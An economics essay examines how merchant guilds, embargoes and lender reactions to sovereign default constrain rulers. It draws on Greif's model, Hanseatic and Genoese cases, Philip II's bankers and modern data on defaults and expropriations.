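A medieval merchant trading abroad often did not know how a city had treated the last merchant. Even if he knew, he had little reason to give up good business for a stranger's sake. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in a 1994 article that a trading city would therefore keep its promises to all its foreign merchants only if some organization could call on them all to stop trading there. They had in mind the merchant guild, an association of traders whose officers could declare an embargo. Greif sets out their model again in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

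### A city and its merchants

Each year x merchants bring goods to a city, and f(x) is the total value of their trade. For each unit of value, the city collects a tax of τ and spends c on protection, so an honest city earns (τ − c)f(x) a year. The merchants' costs are κ per unit, so each merchant earns (1 − τ − κ)f(x)/x. The city can cheat a fraction ε of the merchants by taking their taxes and leaving them unprotected. This saves the city εc·f(x), while each victim loses his goods and earns −(τ + κ)f(x)/x. Greif uses the saving to represent anything a city might gain from abusing merchants, including the goods it could seize.

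The value of trade rises with the number of merchants until it peaks at x*, which Greif calls the efficient volume of trade. The curve is flat at its peak, so gaining or losing one merchant there hardly changes the value. Since the merchants are all alike, the city can do without any one of them, though it badly needs them as a group.

Suppose x counts merchants in tens and f(x) = x(200 − x). Trade then peaks at 10,000 a year with 1,000 merchants (x = 100). With τ = 0.10 and c = 0.05, the city collects 1,000 in tax, spends 500 on protection and keeps 500. If ten merchants leave, trade falls only to 9,999 and the city loses 0.05 a year. With δ = 0.8, so that γ = 4, that loss is worth 0.2 today, compared with the 5 the city saves by cheating those ten merchants.

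Different numbers would not rescue them. If the city cheats a fraction ε of its merchants once, loses only those merchants and is honest afterwards, it earns

f(x)(τ − c(1 − ε)) + γ(τ − c)f(x(1 − ε))

The first term is this year's income and the second is the present value of later income from the merchants who still come. As ε rises from zero, the total changes at the rate

c·f(x) − γ(τ − c)·x·f′(x)

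where f′(x) is the value that one more merchant adds. At x* this is zero, so the second term disappears, and the first is always positive. The city therefore gains by cheating at least a few merchants, however patient it is and whatever tax it charges. This is Greif's Proposition 4.1, for merchants who know only how the city has treated them personally.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) point out in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that the result depends on how much the city saves by cheating. In Greif's model, abandoning 1% of the merchants saves 1% of the whole protection bill. If it saved only the cost of protecting the trade those merchants add, the city in the example would gain 0.05 instead of 5, while losing 0.2. It would then have no reason to cheat, and the merchants would need no guild. But von der Fehr and Harbord agree that the original result holds if the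 city takes the merchants' goods, the more serious kind of breach.

### When news spreads

Greif next supposes that victims talk, so that for every merchant the city cheats, up to K merchants, including the victim, hear of it and leave. Let K be 10. Cheating ten merchants now drives away 100 and costs the city 20, which is more than the 5 it saves. But if the city cheats only one merchant, it saves 0.5 and loses 0.2 from the ten departures, so it still gains. Proposition 4.2 extends this to any fixed K. The second term in the rate of change is multiplied by K, but it is still zero because it was zero before.

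This sounds more damaging to word of mouth than it is, because the proposition concerns honest trade at exactly x*. With fewer merchants each is worth more, and the city will be honest if

c·f(x) ≤ γ(τ − c)·x·f′(x)

In the example, the city is honest with up to 857 merchants even if no news spreads, and their trade is worth 98% of the maximum. If K is 10, the number rises to about 987. A less patient city, with δ = 0.6, would be honest with only 500 merchants if no news spread, and a quarter of the value of trade would be lost, but K = 10 would raise the number to about 966.

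So gossip could replace most of what a guild did if every merchant who heard that a city had broken an agreement left. Greif doubts that they would have. News traveled slowly, agreements were vague, and merchants could honestly disagree about whether a city had broken one. Merchants did sometimes act together without a formal organization. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff rather than the usual 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he gave way. But he had injured all of them, so each was defending his own interests. It is harder to see why a merchant whom a city had treated well would leave.

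### What an embargo adds

A guild does not need to know more than its members do. In Greif's third version of the model, the guild discovers a breach with a probability at least equal to the share of merchants cheated, so a city that cheats ten of its 1,000 merchants may run only a 1% risk of discovery. If the guild does find out, it announces an embargo and all the merchants stay away. The city then loses 500 a year permanently, which is worth 2,000 today, so a 1% risk of an embargo means an expected loss of 20.

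In general, cheating a fraction ε saves εc·f(x*) and carries an expected loss of at least εγ(τ − c)f(x*). Both are proportional to ε·f(x*), so the city will be honest if

c ≤ γ(τ − c)

The condition in Proposition 4.3 no longer depends on the number of victims, so a city that would not cheat everyone will not cheat one merchant either. With c = 0.05 and τ = 0.10, the condition holds if δ is at least 0.5.

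| Who leaves after a breach | Merchants cheated | City's gain | City's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the victims | 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Ten times the number cheated | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Ten times the number cheated | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Everyone, if the guild finds out | 10 | 5 | at least 20 |
| Everyone, if the guild finds out | 1 | 0.5 | at least 2 |

The merchants in this model know from the start that the city will cheat whenever it would gain from cheating, so nobody learns anything about its character. In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), v is close to zero for each merchant, and s can be large only because the guild can call everyone away.

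The guild also has to be big enough to deter the city. In the example, it needs at least 250 of the 1,000 merchants if it can call away only its own members and the chance of discovery equals the share of its members the city has cheated. A guild of 100 could not even protect its own members if the city cheated all of them at once, because the city would save 50 and lose only 20.

### The temptation to break an embargo

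Once an embargo begins, each merchant who remains becomes more valuable to the city. With 1,000 merchants present, cheating ten of them saves the city 5 and costs it 0.2. With only 500 left, cheating ten saves 7.5 and costs about 20, so the city has good reason to protect them. Each remaining merchant also earns 50% more, since fewer merchants share the trade. A breach against some merchants can therefore reassure the rest, because it can leave them safer and richer. This may help answer Barzel's puzzle about the Italians who kept lending to Henry III, since the ruin of the Jewish lenders left the king more dependent on them.

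An embargo that merchants can safely ignore is a weak threat. In the example, up to 857 merchants could trade with the city despite the embargo, each protected by the value of his future business to the city. The city's income would fall from 500 a year to 490, a loss worth about 41 today. If the guild had a 1% chance of discovering that the city had cheated ten merchants, the expected loss would be 0.4, much less than the 5 the city saved by cheating. Bankers would be similarly tempted to ignore a call to stop lending to a king such as Philip II of Spain, as would subjects called on to resist a ruler who had wronged their neighbors.

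In Proposition 4.3, merchants obey the embargo because they expect the city to cheat anyone who breaks it. Greif finds this implausible, because a city desperate for trade would welcome merchants who broke the embargo. He concludes that guilds had to be able to punish their own members.

Some merchant groups used force to make their members obey an embargo. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway, and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. During an embargo of Novgorod, the penalty for smuggling was death. More often, in Greif's view, guilds relied on their privileges at home. A guild usually controlled retail trade in its own town, and a member who disobeyed could lose the comfortable income he earned there. Under Flemish rules of 1240, anyone who defied a guild's ban could not sell, lodge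 or eat with the other merchants, and any merchant who ignored this exclusion was fined.

### Bruges and the German merchants

German merchants obtained trading privileges in Bruges in 1252 and set up an office there, called a Kontor, but the city repeatedly violated the privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their business to the town of Aardenburg. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then kept its word to the Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans.

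Greif's explanation is that the Italians and Spaniards were well organized, while the Kontor had authority only over Germans who were in Bruges, so it could not stop other Germans from arriving during an embargo. The German towns gradually learned to act together. When Bremen refused to join the embargo of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. The city gave in and respected their charters, and Flemish trade flourished for about fifty years.

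Bruges broke its promises to the Germans before they organized and kept similar promises afterwards. This is close to the best comparison for telling whether a ruler is restrained by what others infer from a breach or by their being organized. The Italians and Spaniards had joined the boycott of 1280 but went on trading in Bruges while it mistreated the Germans, which counts against the view that a breach warns everyone. However, they may have fared better than the Germans simply because they were worth more to the city. Greif notes that Italian cities were big enough to matter in any port where they traded, whereas most German towns were not.

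There is also some doubt that the threat of expulsion made the difference. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018) point out in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* that Bremen did not apply for readmission until 1358. Its merchants traded successfully on their own for 74 years, using their connections in Scandinavia, Flanders and England. Bremen was also the only town that the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, ever expelled for refusing to join an embargo.

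The Hansa's best-known embargo began in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate German merchants for losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. The league threatened any town or merchant that disobeyed with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, a member town, and Kampen, a non-member. Kampen accepted and Cologne refused. According to museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, grain became scarce, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemish had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands.

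Dessí and Ogilvie report in *Social Capital and Collusion* that merchants from inside and outside the league smuggled goods despite even this embargo, and that Flemish rulers later rewarded the main embargo breakers, Kampen and Nuremberg, with extensive privileges. The embargo probably still worked because grain was hard to replace. They accept that a large group could do damage with a partial embargo if its goods had no close substitutes.

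Later embargoes were less successful. In 1388 the Prussian towns, which had no direct stake in a new quarrel with Flanders, kept trading and received special concessions for doing so. The Hansa chose not to expel them. After four years of negotiation, it had dropped many of its demands but obtained £11,100 in Flemish money for goods Bruges had confiscated. In 1435 the Hansa closed its London office and declared an embargo on England, which Cologne ignored.

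### Compensation as a way to end an embargo

If guilds rarely punished embargo breakers, something else must have made most merchants obey the embargoes. Von der Fehr and Harbord think it was the guilds' practice of demanding compensation for the victims and returning as soon as the city paid. The city could quickly get all its merchants back by paying, so it could do without anyone who had broken the embargo.

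Suppose the city in the example has cheated ten merchants and 857 others defy the embargo. The city could treat them honestly and earn 490 a year. But if it leaves them unprotected this year, it saves 490. It can then pay the ten victims compensation worth 5 and welcome back all 1,000 merchants, whose extra trade in later years is worth 41 today. The city comes out 526 ahead. Merchants who foresee this will stay away even if the guild doesn't threaten them.

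Guilds did demand compensation. Von der Fehr and Harbord list ten payments by Bruges to German merchants between 1360 and 1498. The largest was £18,000, in a case involving piracy, but in 1397 the city paid £107 for damage in a hostel. The smaller payment is encouraging for parties a ruler could do without, because the victims of such a small loss can hardly have mattered much to Bruges individually.

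The theory fits the treatment of embargo breakers less well. In the model, the city cheats them, but the rulers of Flanders rewarded Kampen and Nuremberg, and the Prussian towns received concessions. A merchant who knew this history would have expected to profit from breaking the next embargo.

Genoa's quarrel with Tabriz, a Persian city on the route to India and China, shows that a ruler may promise compensation just to get the merchants back. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa declared an embargo. Genoa took the embargo seriously. When the merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and went home through Tabriz in 1343, his father had to explain the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take the shortest route and he had carried no merchandise.

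In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz promised to repay the victims and treat the Genoese well in future. Genoa lifted the embargo, and its merchants hurried back. Attackers then robbed them and killed many, causing losses of 200,000 lire. Von der Fehr and Harbord count Tabriz as a successful demand for compensation, but their account stops before the attacks, which Greif describes. In their model the guild returns only after it has been paid, but Genoa seems to have settled for a promise.

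A later ruler invited both the Genoese and the Venetians to return, but could not give them the guarantees they wanted. A historian whom Greif quotes says the Italians "felt it was unsafe to trust a mere promise." Genoa had no authority over the Venetians, so if they had not suffered in the attacks themselves, their caution seems to have come from seeing what happened to their rivals, as the warning view predicts.

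### Protection or monopoly

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, reject Greif's account of why guilds existed. They point out that most merchant guilds were associations of local traders. Foreign merchants could boycott a city by staying at home, but local traders lived under the ruler who had wronged them and could expect punishment for joining a boycott.

They think rulers supported guilds mainly as a way to tax trade. Suppose a town's trade could yield 100 in tax in a good year and 60 in a bad one, both equally likely, and the ruler cannot tell which kind of year it has been. A dishonest tax collector can report a bad year every time and keep the difference. The ruler would like to sell him the right to collect the tax, but medieval tax collectors were often minor knights, priests or even peasants who could not pay in advance. The ruler instead gives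 a monopoly to a group of merchants, who can pay 20 in advance and 60 at the end of each year, and so he receives 80, the full average. Customers pay for the monopoly through higher prices.

Dessí and Ogilvie also argue that guilds made trade more dangerous, since the guilds of rival cities fought each other in ports such as Acre and Constantinople. Most large ports had several foreign guilds, and a ruler could mistreat one of them while staying on good terms with the rest. When the Pisans declared an embargo of Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. By the 1320s seven foreign guilds had privileges in Cyprus. If they had been of equal size, each would have had about 14% of the merchants, well below the 25% needed in the earlier example. Even when merchants are organized into guilds, a ruler may still be able to do without any one guild.

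Greif replies that a cartel would have reduced trade, whereas trade tended to grow once foreign merchants had secure rights. After Genoa signed a security agreement with the ruler of North Africa in 1161, its trade there more than doubled, though the accompanying cut in customs duties was small. He also asks why rulers would help foreign merchants organize if guilds only took money from rulers. In his model the ruler benefits because merchants can believe the ruler's promises, so more of them come.

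The North African case does not really show that guilds were necessary. Greif attributes the agreement's success to a political alliance between the two sides, and Dessí and Ogilvie say there is no evidence that a guarantee to a guild made trade safer than one to individual merchants. Dessí and Ogilvie's theory also gives rulers a reason to welcome foreign guilds, because they too paid for privileges. But the theory has its own commitment problem, since a ruler could accept a guild's advance payment and then cancel its monopoly. The guild must have some reason to think he won't.

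The two accounts are partly compatible. Von der Fehr and Harbord observe that a guild that can control its membership can support more trade than isolated merchants could, but may not want to. In the example, profit per merchant rises as the number of merchants falls, so the guild would prefer to be small. But if it had fewer than 857 members, the city could safely trade with outsiders. The guild would therefore settle on 857, the number who would have been safe without it. It might admit more if the city offered lower taxes.

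A guild that overcharged its customers could still protect its members, which is what matters to a dispensable merchant. But it would protect him only if he was a member and it thought his case was worth pursuing. Greif leaves out the second condition by treating the guild as an automaton that announces an embargo whenever it discovers a breach. Real guild officers had other interests. Zoomer (2024), in *‘To his utter undoing in this world’*, finds that the Hansa's member towns often put their own priorities ahead of problems that affected only one merchant or a small group.

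Jürgen Voet was one such merchant. In 1480 pirates took an English ship carrying Hanseatic goods. Voet, who spoke for the affected merchants, claimed that a fleet from Kampen had bought some of the goods and sold them at home. Kampen, by then a Hansa town, denied this but offered to investigate in its own court if the merchants agreed not to appeal to any other. Voet refused. He also rejected Kampen's later offer to bring in its own ruler or other Hansa towns of its region as neutral parties. The Hansa's rules discouraged members from taking their disputes to outside authorities, so Voet spent 18 years pleading with Hanseatic courts and assemblies. In 1498, still without a settlement, he asked the towns' representatives to forgive him for turning to his own ruler, the duke of Cleves.

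## What other lenders do after a default

A bank that hears about another bank's losses is in much the same position as a merchant who heard that Bruges had cheated someone else. The bank has lost nothing itself and may profit by taking over business the victim gives up. Lenders are easier to study than merchants because their contracts usually record who lent how much and when.

Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, used records that every government with World Bank debt must file. They collected data on 54,881 loans and bonds that public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies took out between 1970 and 2020, and identified 1,886 private foreign lenders.

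### How soon somebody lends again

Earlier estimates put the typical defaulter's exclusion from credit markets at three to seven years. Economists usually counted a country as back in the market only when its total debt to private foreign lenders rose, and many assumed that nobody would lend to it until it settled with the lenders it hadn't paid. But a government that borrows 50 from one bank while repaying 80 to others is getting credit, even though its total debt falls.

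Graf von Luckner and Horn therefore counted a country as borrowing again once its debt to any single lender rose. By this measure, the median exclusion from borrowing is nine months, versus 36 months by the older method. More than three quarters of defaulters borrowed again before settling with their old lenders. After Ecuador defaulted in 1999, its total debt to private foreign lenders fell for six years in a row, yet it kept getting new loans, including large ones led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA in 2003 and 2004.

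Some of this lending might come from banks protecting themselves. A bank that is owed 100 may lend another 10 so that the country can pay its interest and the bank can avoid recording a loss. A lender with no money outstanding has no such motive, and 45% of defaulters borrowed from at least one such lender within a year. The median wait for a loan from one was 14 months. These lenders are the closest in the data to uninjured counterparts, although some may have lent to the country before and been repaid. The lenders with money outstanding are a mix of injured and uninjured, since a government in default may still be paying some of them.

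So a default does not deter every lender. But by this measure, a country's exclusion ends once a single lender is willing to lend, while s depends on how many others stay away and how much they would have lent.

### Who stays away

More than half of a defaulter's private foreign lenders never lend to it again. Within about five years, the number of lenders with claims on the country falls by half, or around 30. Part of that decline comes from old loans maturing, but the number of lenders making new loans falls even faster at first.

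Graf von Luckner and Horn measured the loss of credit by comparing each lender's new loans to the defaulter with the same lender's loans to other countries that year. This matters because defaults often come in waves, when banks are cutting back everywhere. New credit fell by 53% on average. The drop was about 30% in the year of the default and more than 80% by the fourth year.

If δ is 0.8, losing half of something for ten years is as bad for a ruler as losing about 45% of it for good. The dispensable counterpart in the first example needed an s of only 9%, so a reaction on this scale would easily protect that counterpart if the uninjured lenders took part. We can't tell from the 53% whether they did, because it combines injured and uninjured lenders and leaves out any that had never lent to the country and were put off by the default.

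Lenders with an earlier relationship with the country start to return after the fourth year, and their lending is soon no longer measurably below its old level. But the country's total new borrowing is still about 75% lower after ten years. Graf von Luckner and Horn think this is partly because new lenders are slow to arrive. If they are right, much of the lasting loss of credit comes from lenders that the default did not harm. The totals are harder to interpret than the comparison within each lender, though, because they also include any general withdrawal by banks from poorer countries.

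Those who lend after a default tend to specialize in risky countries. Graf von Luckner and Horn ranked lenders by the average credit rating of the other countries they lent to, and found that a defaulter's lenders fell by about 20 percentile points in this ranking over the following decade. Brazil, which defaulted in 1982, did not regain its earlier standing until the early 2000s. Banks return much sooner than bond investors. Ten years after default, more than half of defaulters had not managed to sell any international bonds.

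One explanation is that all lenders draw the same conclusion from a default but differ in how much risk they will accept. Each lends only if the country's reputation, meaning its estimated chance of repayment, is above some minimum, and lends more the further above it is. Suppose these minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a default lowers the estimated chance of repayment from 90% to 60%. A third of the active lenders stop lending and the rest lend less, so total lending falls by 56%, even if the country offers enough extra interest to cover the added risk.

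In this model, no government can be shut out of borrowing completely. A government that no one lends to has nothing to default on, so it would be a perfectly safe borrower, and somebody would lend to it.

In this version of the view that a breach warns everyone, the victim's protection depends on who the ruler's other partners are. A government that relies on cautious bond investors has a lot to lose by cheating a bank it no longer needs. One that already borrows from lenders that specialize in distressed countries has much less to lose, which may be one reason some countries default repeatedly.

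### Are the lenders punishing or just being careful?

Benczur and Ilut found that banks in the 1970s punished late payers as well as charging them for risk. Benczur and Ilut had no record of how risky the banks thought each country was, so they estimated the risk from facts such as the country's growth, debts and currency reserves. They assumed that these affected the interest rate only by making default more or less likely.

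A country whose arrears equaled 10% of its latest year's loans paid an interest rate about 0.7 percentage points higher than its risk could explain. If it borrows 100 a year and puts off a payment of 10, the surcharge costs it 0.7 the following year, or 7% of the amount it delayed. Ordinary interest adds about 5%, so paying late is like borrowing at 12%, which gives the threshold of 0.89 (1/1.12) for the discount factor.

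A government that never makes the payment and instead pays the surcharge every year is in effect borrowing at only 7%. It will be deterred only if its discount factor is at least about 0.935. The punishment that Benczur and Ilut measured therefore works better against late payment than against repudiation, the breach a dispensable lender has most reason to fear.

The evidence behind these calculations is also thin. Benczur and Ilut had only 154 observations, the effect of arrears is significant only at the 10% level, and the facts they used did not predict default very well. The banks might have become more averse to risk after a default, or might have overestimated the danger of another. Benczur and Ilut doubt the second explanation because the debt crisis of the 1980s is generally thought to have caught lenders by surprise.

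In the longer records, Graf von Luckner and Horn find that a lender charges the same country only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more in the third to fifth years after a default. They cannot tell how much of that increase compensates for risk. The most expensive offers probably don't appear in the data, because governments turned them down.

If banks really were charging more than the risk justified, why did nobody undercut them? One answer comes from a theory of lending by the economists Kletzer and Wright, in which a newcomer who lends to a defaulter can expect to be cheated, because the defaulter's old lenders would take it back afterwards. Economists call this "cheating the cheater". It resembles Greif's assumption that a city would cheat any merchant who broke an embargo, and it raises the same doubt about whether a ruler desperate for money would really do so.

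### Philip II and the Genoese

Philip II of Spain needed to borrow large sums quickly because he was at war in every year of his reign, from 1556 to 1598, and the silver he received from America varied enormously from year to year. He stopped paying his bankers four times. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 of his short-term loan contracts from 1566 to 1600 to find out why his bankers kept lending to him.

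Genoese families provided about two thirds of the money that bankers lent to Philip II of Spain. In September 1575 Philip suspended payments on 12.3 million ducats, nearly twice his annual revenue, and the Genoese stopped lending. His officials tried to divide them by offering better terms on old debts to anyone who would make a new loan. They negotiated at length with Lorenzo Spinola and Nicolao de Grimaldo, from the two largest lending families, but reached no agreement. In 1577 Philip settled with the bankers as a group. He agreed to repay 62% of what he owed, on average, and they made him a large new loan.

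Contracts tied the Genoese lenders together, although they had no guild that could order an embargo. They lent in overlapping groups, used one another's bonds as security and collected one another's debts. In 1569, for example, Lucián Centurión and Agustín Spinola lent the king 80,000 ducats and were to get half of it back through six other Genoese bankers. If the two had made a separate deal with the king, the others could have kept that half. Many of the families had also intermarried.

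These ties were tested again when Philip stopped payments in 1596. Ambrosio Spinola negotiated for the other bankers while discussing a special deal for himself, but in the end they all settled on the same terms.

When Philip II of Spain suspended payments to his lenders in 1575, he exempted the Fugger, a German banking family, because he needed them to move money to his army in Flanders. He went on paying what he owed them. But when their agent in Spain proposed a new loan, Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that the agent must be stopped. If they didn't do everything the Spaniards demanded, he wrote, the king would "mistreat us like the Genoese, whose fate we have before our own eyes." The family continued to transfer money but made no new loans until 1580.

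In the letter, the Fugger inferred their own danger from what Philip had done to someone else. Drelichman and Voth read it as an example of cheating the cheater. On their reading, Philip needed more than the Fugger could provide, so he would eventually have to settle with the Genoese and would then have no reason to repay the Fugger. In the passage they quote, the Fugger had a simpler fear, that the king would keep asking for more and punish them when they refused. That fear would have made sense even if the Genoese had been badly organized. The Fugger also had direct experience of default, since Philip's first two payment stops had affected their loans to him.

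The Genoese don't seem to have learned much about Philip's character from the default. More than a fifth of the contracts mention earlier agreements that had not been completely fulfilled, so his bankers already knew he didn't always keep his word. After the settlement, the same families went back to lending to him, which they would not have done so readily if they had just discovered he was dishonest. Bankers who had lent recently supplied 91% of his loans in the seven years before the default and 89% in the seven years after.

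Contracts and family held the Genoese together, while fear kept the Fugger away. Philip faced both problems at once, and it is hard to say which mattered more to him. Drelichman and Voth reject an older explanation, that he gave in because the Genoese had stopped moving money to Flanders, which caused his unpaid troops to mutiny and sack Antwerp in 1576. Other bankers, including the Fugger, moved 2.1 million ducats during the suspension, and the king sent the mutineers more than twice what they were owed before the sack. Philip may instead have settled because he could afford to. Revenue from sales taxes nearly tripled between 1575 and 1576, and silver shipments also rose sharply.

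Small bankers got better terms than their importance would suggest. The settlement of 1577 covered 93% of the debt in default. The rest was owed to small bankers who had taken no part in the negotiations, and Philip later offered them the same terms. He may have thought the sum too small to quarrel over, but his offer is also what we would expect if an organized group's bargain protected lenders outside the group.

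Groups as cohesive as the Genoese seem to have been rare. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) looked at three centuries of government borrowing and found little evidence that creditors colluded to deprive defaulters of new loans. Tomz thinks investors judged each borrower by its record. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt 2021) explains that Tomz divides governments into "stalwarts", "fair-weather" borrowers that repay in good times, and "lemons" that default in bad times and sometimes in good ones too. On this account, lenders think much worse of a government that defaults in a boom than of one that defaults in a slump, and they don't need to consult each other to do so.

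One exception to this lack of coordination came in 1827, after Spain had tried to list a new bond while in default on its old ones. The London Stock Exchange's committee refused to recognize trades in new bonds from any government in default. Graf von Luckner and Horn cite the rule as an early example of exclusion from bond markets. The rule prevented even investors who had lost nothing and were willing to take the risk from trading the new bonds on the exchange.

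### Paying some lenders and not others

Governments in financial trouble rarely stop paying everyone, as they might if one default had already lost them every lender's trust. That they choose whom to pay suggests they expect each lender to look mainly at its own treatment.

*Creditors’ Seniority and Sovereign Risk* (Ferrero, Kambou and Keita, 2026) ranks lenders to 119 low-income and emerging economies by the share of the debt owed to each group that was in default between 1980 and 2022. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank ranked first, with the smallest share in default, followed by other governments and then private lenders, with commercial banks last. *The Seniority Structure of Sovereign Debt* (Schlegl, Trebesch and Wright, 2019) also puts the IMF and the World Bank first, but finds that borrowing governments usually treated private lenders better than government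 lenders.

Both rankings begin with the lenders a government most needs in a crisis. The IMF lends when private lenders won't, so a government has a selfish reason to keep paying it, whatever anyone else thinks. Commercial banks resume lending to defaulters much sooner than bond investors do, so a government loses less by not paying them. That may be partly why banks come last in Ferrero and colleagues' ranking.

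The favored lenders' behavior after a default is harder to reconcile with the idea that a default alarms lenders in general. Graf von Luckner and Horn left official lenders out of their study because these typically lend more around a default, when private lenders are lending less. For official lenders s is negative, meaning that the ruler gains cooperation from them after breaking its word to somebody else. But governments and international institutions often lend to contain a crisis, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a lender would do if it cared only about being repaid.

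Philip II also defaulted selectively. He suspended payment on his short-term loans but never rescheduled his long-term bonds. Bondholders still sometimes received less than he had promised when the taxes funding a bond fell short, and he stopped the interest on bonds that his bankers held as security. He considered forcing worse terms on bondholders but decided against it. When he settled with the bankers in 1577, he repaid them with new long-term bonds. He would have had much less to offer them if he had also cheated the bondholders, so his need to settle with the bankers may have partly protected the bondholders.

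### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of which were at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for investors. The EU recently had to decide how to treat Russia, which was not going to entrust any more money to Europe. It could do without Russia as a depositor, but it still needed the other central banks, which hold large amounts of euros.

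In 2025 the European Commission proposed using cash from frozen Russian reserves, which had built up at Euroclear, to fund a loan that Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. The Commission said this was not confiscation, because Russia would keep its legal claim to the money. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, warned that other countries might withdraw their reserves from the euro area if they saw that politicians could dispose of a central bank's money. The European Central Bank also worried about confidence in the euro. In December 2025 EU leaders decided instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets and to keep the Russian reserves frozen indefinitely.

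Fear of a spillover was one of their reasons, but Belgium was also afraid that it would have to cover the loss if Russia won in court. Still, people with a great deal at stake took the spillover argument seriously, and it is the same argument that is supposed to protect a counterpart the ruler can do without.

It is less clear that they were right about the other central banks. The 2022 freeze was a warning, but the euro's share of the world's foreign currency reserves stayed at about a fifth over the next three years. Central banks did buy more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of those years, about twice their typical annual purchases in the previous decade, and foreign governments cannot freeze gold that a country keeps at home. Some of that buying had other causes, such as inflation. Freezing money is also milder than spending it, so reserve holders might have reacted more strongly to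 the loan. A central bank whose government never expects to quarrel with Europe would have had little reason to move its euros after either the freeze or the loan.

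## What foreign investors and bondholders do when a government breaks another's contract

If breaking one contract makes everyone distrust a government, it should default on its debts at about the same time as it seizes foreign companies. Tomz and Wright tested this prediction against records from 1929 to 2004.

### Defaults and seizures in different decades

A national government counted as defaulting whenever it missed a payment to private foreign lenders or made them accept worse terms. Expropriation included nationalizing a foreign company, forcing its owners to sell, taking over its management, or making it accept a new contract, even if the government paid compensation. Defaults were most common in the 1930s and the 1980s, while expropriations peaked in the 1970s.

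Many countries did both eventually, though usually not at the same time.

| Number of countries, 1929–2004 | Never expropriated | Expropriated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 | 14 |
| Defaulted at least once | 35 | 60 |

Of the 74 countries that expropriated foreign companies, 81% also defaulted at some point, compared with 40% of the 88 that did not expropriate. A lender therefore has some reason to trust a country less after its government seizes a mine. Part of the difference must come from wealth and how long a country has been independent, since the countries that did neither include rich ones such as Switzerland and Canada, and others, such as Estonia, that were independent for only part of the period.

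Alternating waves of defaults and expropriations are harder to explain if every breach damages the same reputation. Debt payments are fixed, so they hurt most in a recession, whereas a mine is most worth seizing when its profits are high. Suppose a default is worth 10 to a government in a recession and 4 in a boom, while seizing a mine is worth 4 in a recession and 10 in a boom. If each breach carries its own penalty of 7, the government defaults in recessions and seizes mines in booms. Now suppose that one breach loses everyone's trust, for a penalty of 12, and that a second breach adds no further penalty. The government commits both in the first recession or boom, because together they are worth 14. With a shared penalty of 16, it commits neither. So different temptations produce alternating waves only if the penalties are at least partly separate. Similarly, when Tomz and Wright's simulations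 made honoring both contracts worth three times as much as the two separate rewards combined, defaults and expropriations almost always coincided.

Developing countries' foreign capital shifted from direct investment, meaning businesses that foreigners own and run, towards loans between the 1970s and the 1980s. One suggestion is that governments may break whichever contracts they have most of, but Eden, Kraay and Qian (2012), in *Sovereign defaults and expropriations*, found no systematic relation between expropriations and the level of direct investment in developing countries since the 1970s. Defaults and expropriations tended to occur in the same countries in the long run, but they were uncorrelated in the short run, and a recent instance of one was little help in predicting the other.

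Defaults and expropriations had different warning signs. Defaults tended to follow rapid borrowing and slow growth. Expropriations had no clear link to growth, were less likely under right-wing governments and tended to recur. A mining company therefore has reason to worry when a government seizes another company, but it can learn little from a default about its own risk over the next few years. It might welcome the default if the government would otherwise have raised the company's taxes to pay the banks.

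### Investment and trade after a default

Some foreign companies pull back after a default that has not hurt them. Fuentes and Saravia found that the fall in direct investment after a default came mainly from creditor countries. The unpaid loans in their study were from governments, but the investors were mostly private firms, so most of the firms that pulled back had lost nothing themselves and were simply from the same country as the unpaid lender.

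Foreign firms that invested less after a default may have done so because they could not get insurance, rather than out of fear or anger. Fuentes and Saravia quote a 2006 Argentine newspaper report in which diplomats said that firms from their countries could not insure investments in Argentina because it had not paid its debts. A firm that thinks an investment is safe may still give it up if it cannot insure it. The size of the default made little difference to the fall in investment, which would make sense if insurers turned away defaulters regardless of how much they owed. The fall was largest soon after the default, and countries that had defaulted more often received less investment.

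Fuentes and Saravia found no decline in defaulters' investment abroad. They tested for one because Bulow and Rogoff's argument depends on a defaulter being able to keep savings abroad, although owning a foreign business is different from keeping deposits in a foreign bank.

Economists disagree about whether trade follows the same pattern. Andrew Rose estimated in 2005 that trade between a defaulter and its creditor countries fell by about 8% a year, for up to 15 years. Martinez and Sandleris found that trade with other countries fell just as much, which is hard to explain as creditors restricting trade to punish the defaulter, unless many countries that had lost nothing joined in. Tomz studied three centuries of government borrowing and found no evidence that creditors explicitly used trade sanctions against defaulters.

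Spreading distrust does not explain the general fall in trade well either. It should have reduced investment from all countries first, because a factory owner has to trust the government for much longer than an exporter does. Panizza and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that governments repay to avoid sanctions or the loss of foreign credit, and more support for the idea that they repay to avoid the harm a default does at home.

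### Investors who watch their compatriots

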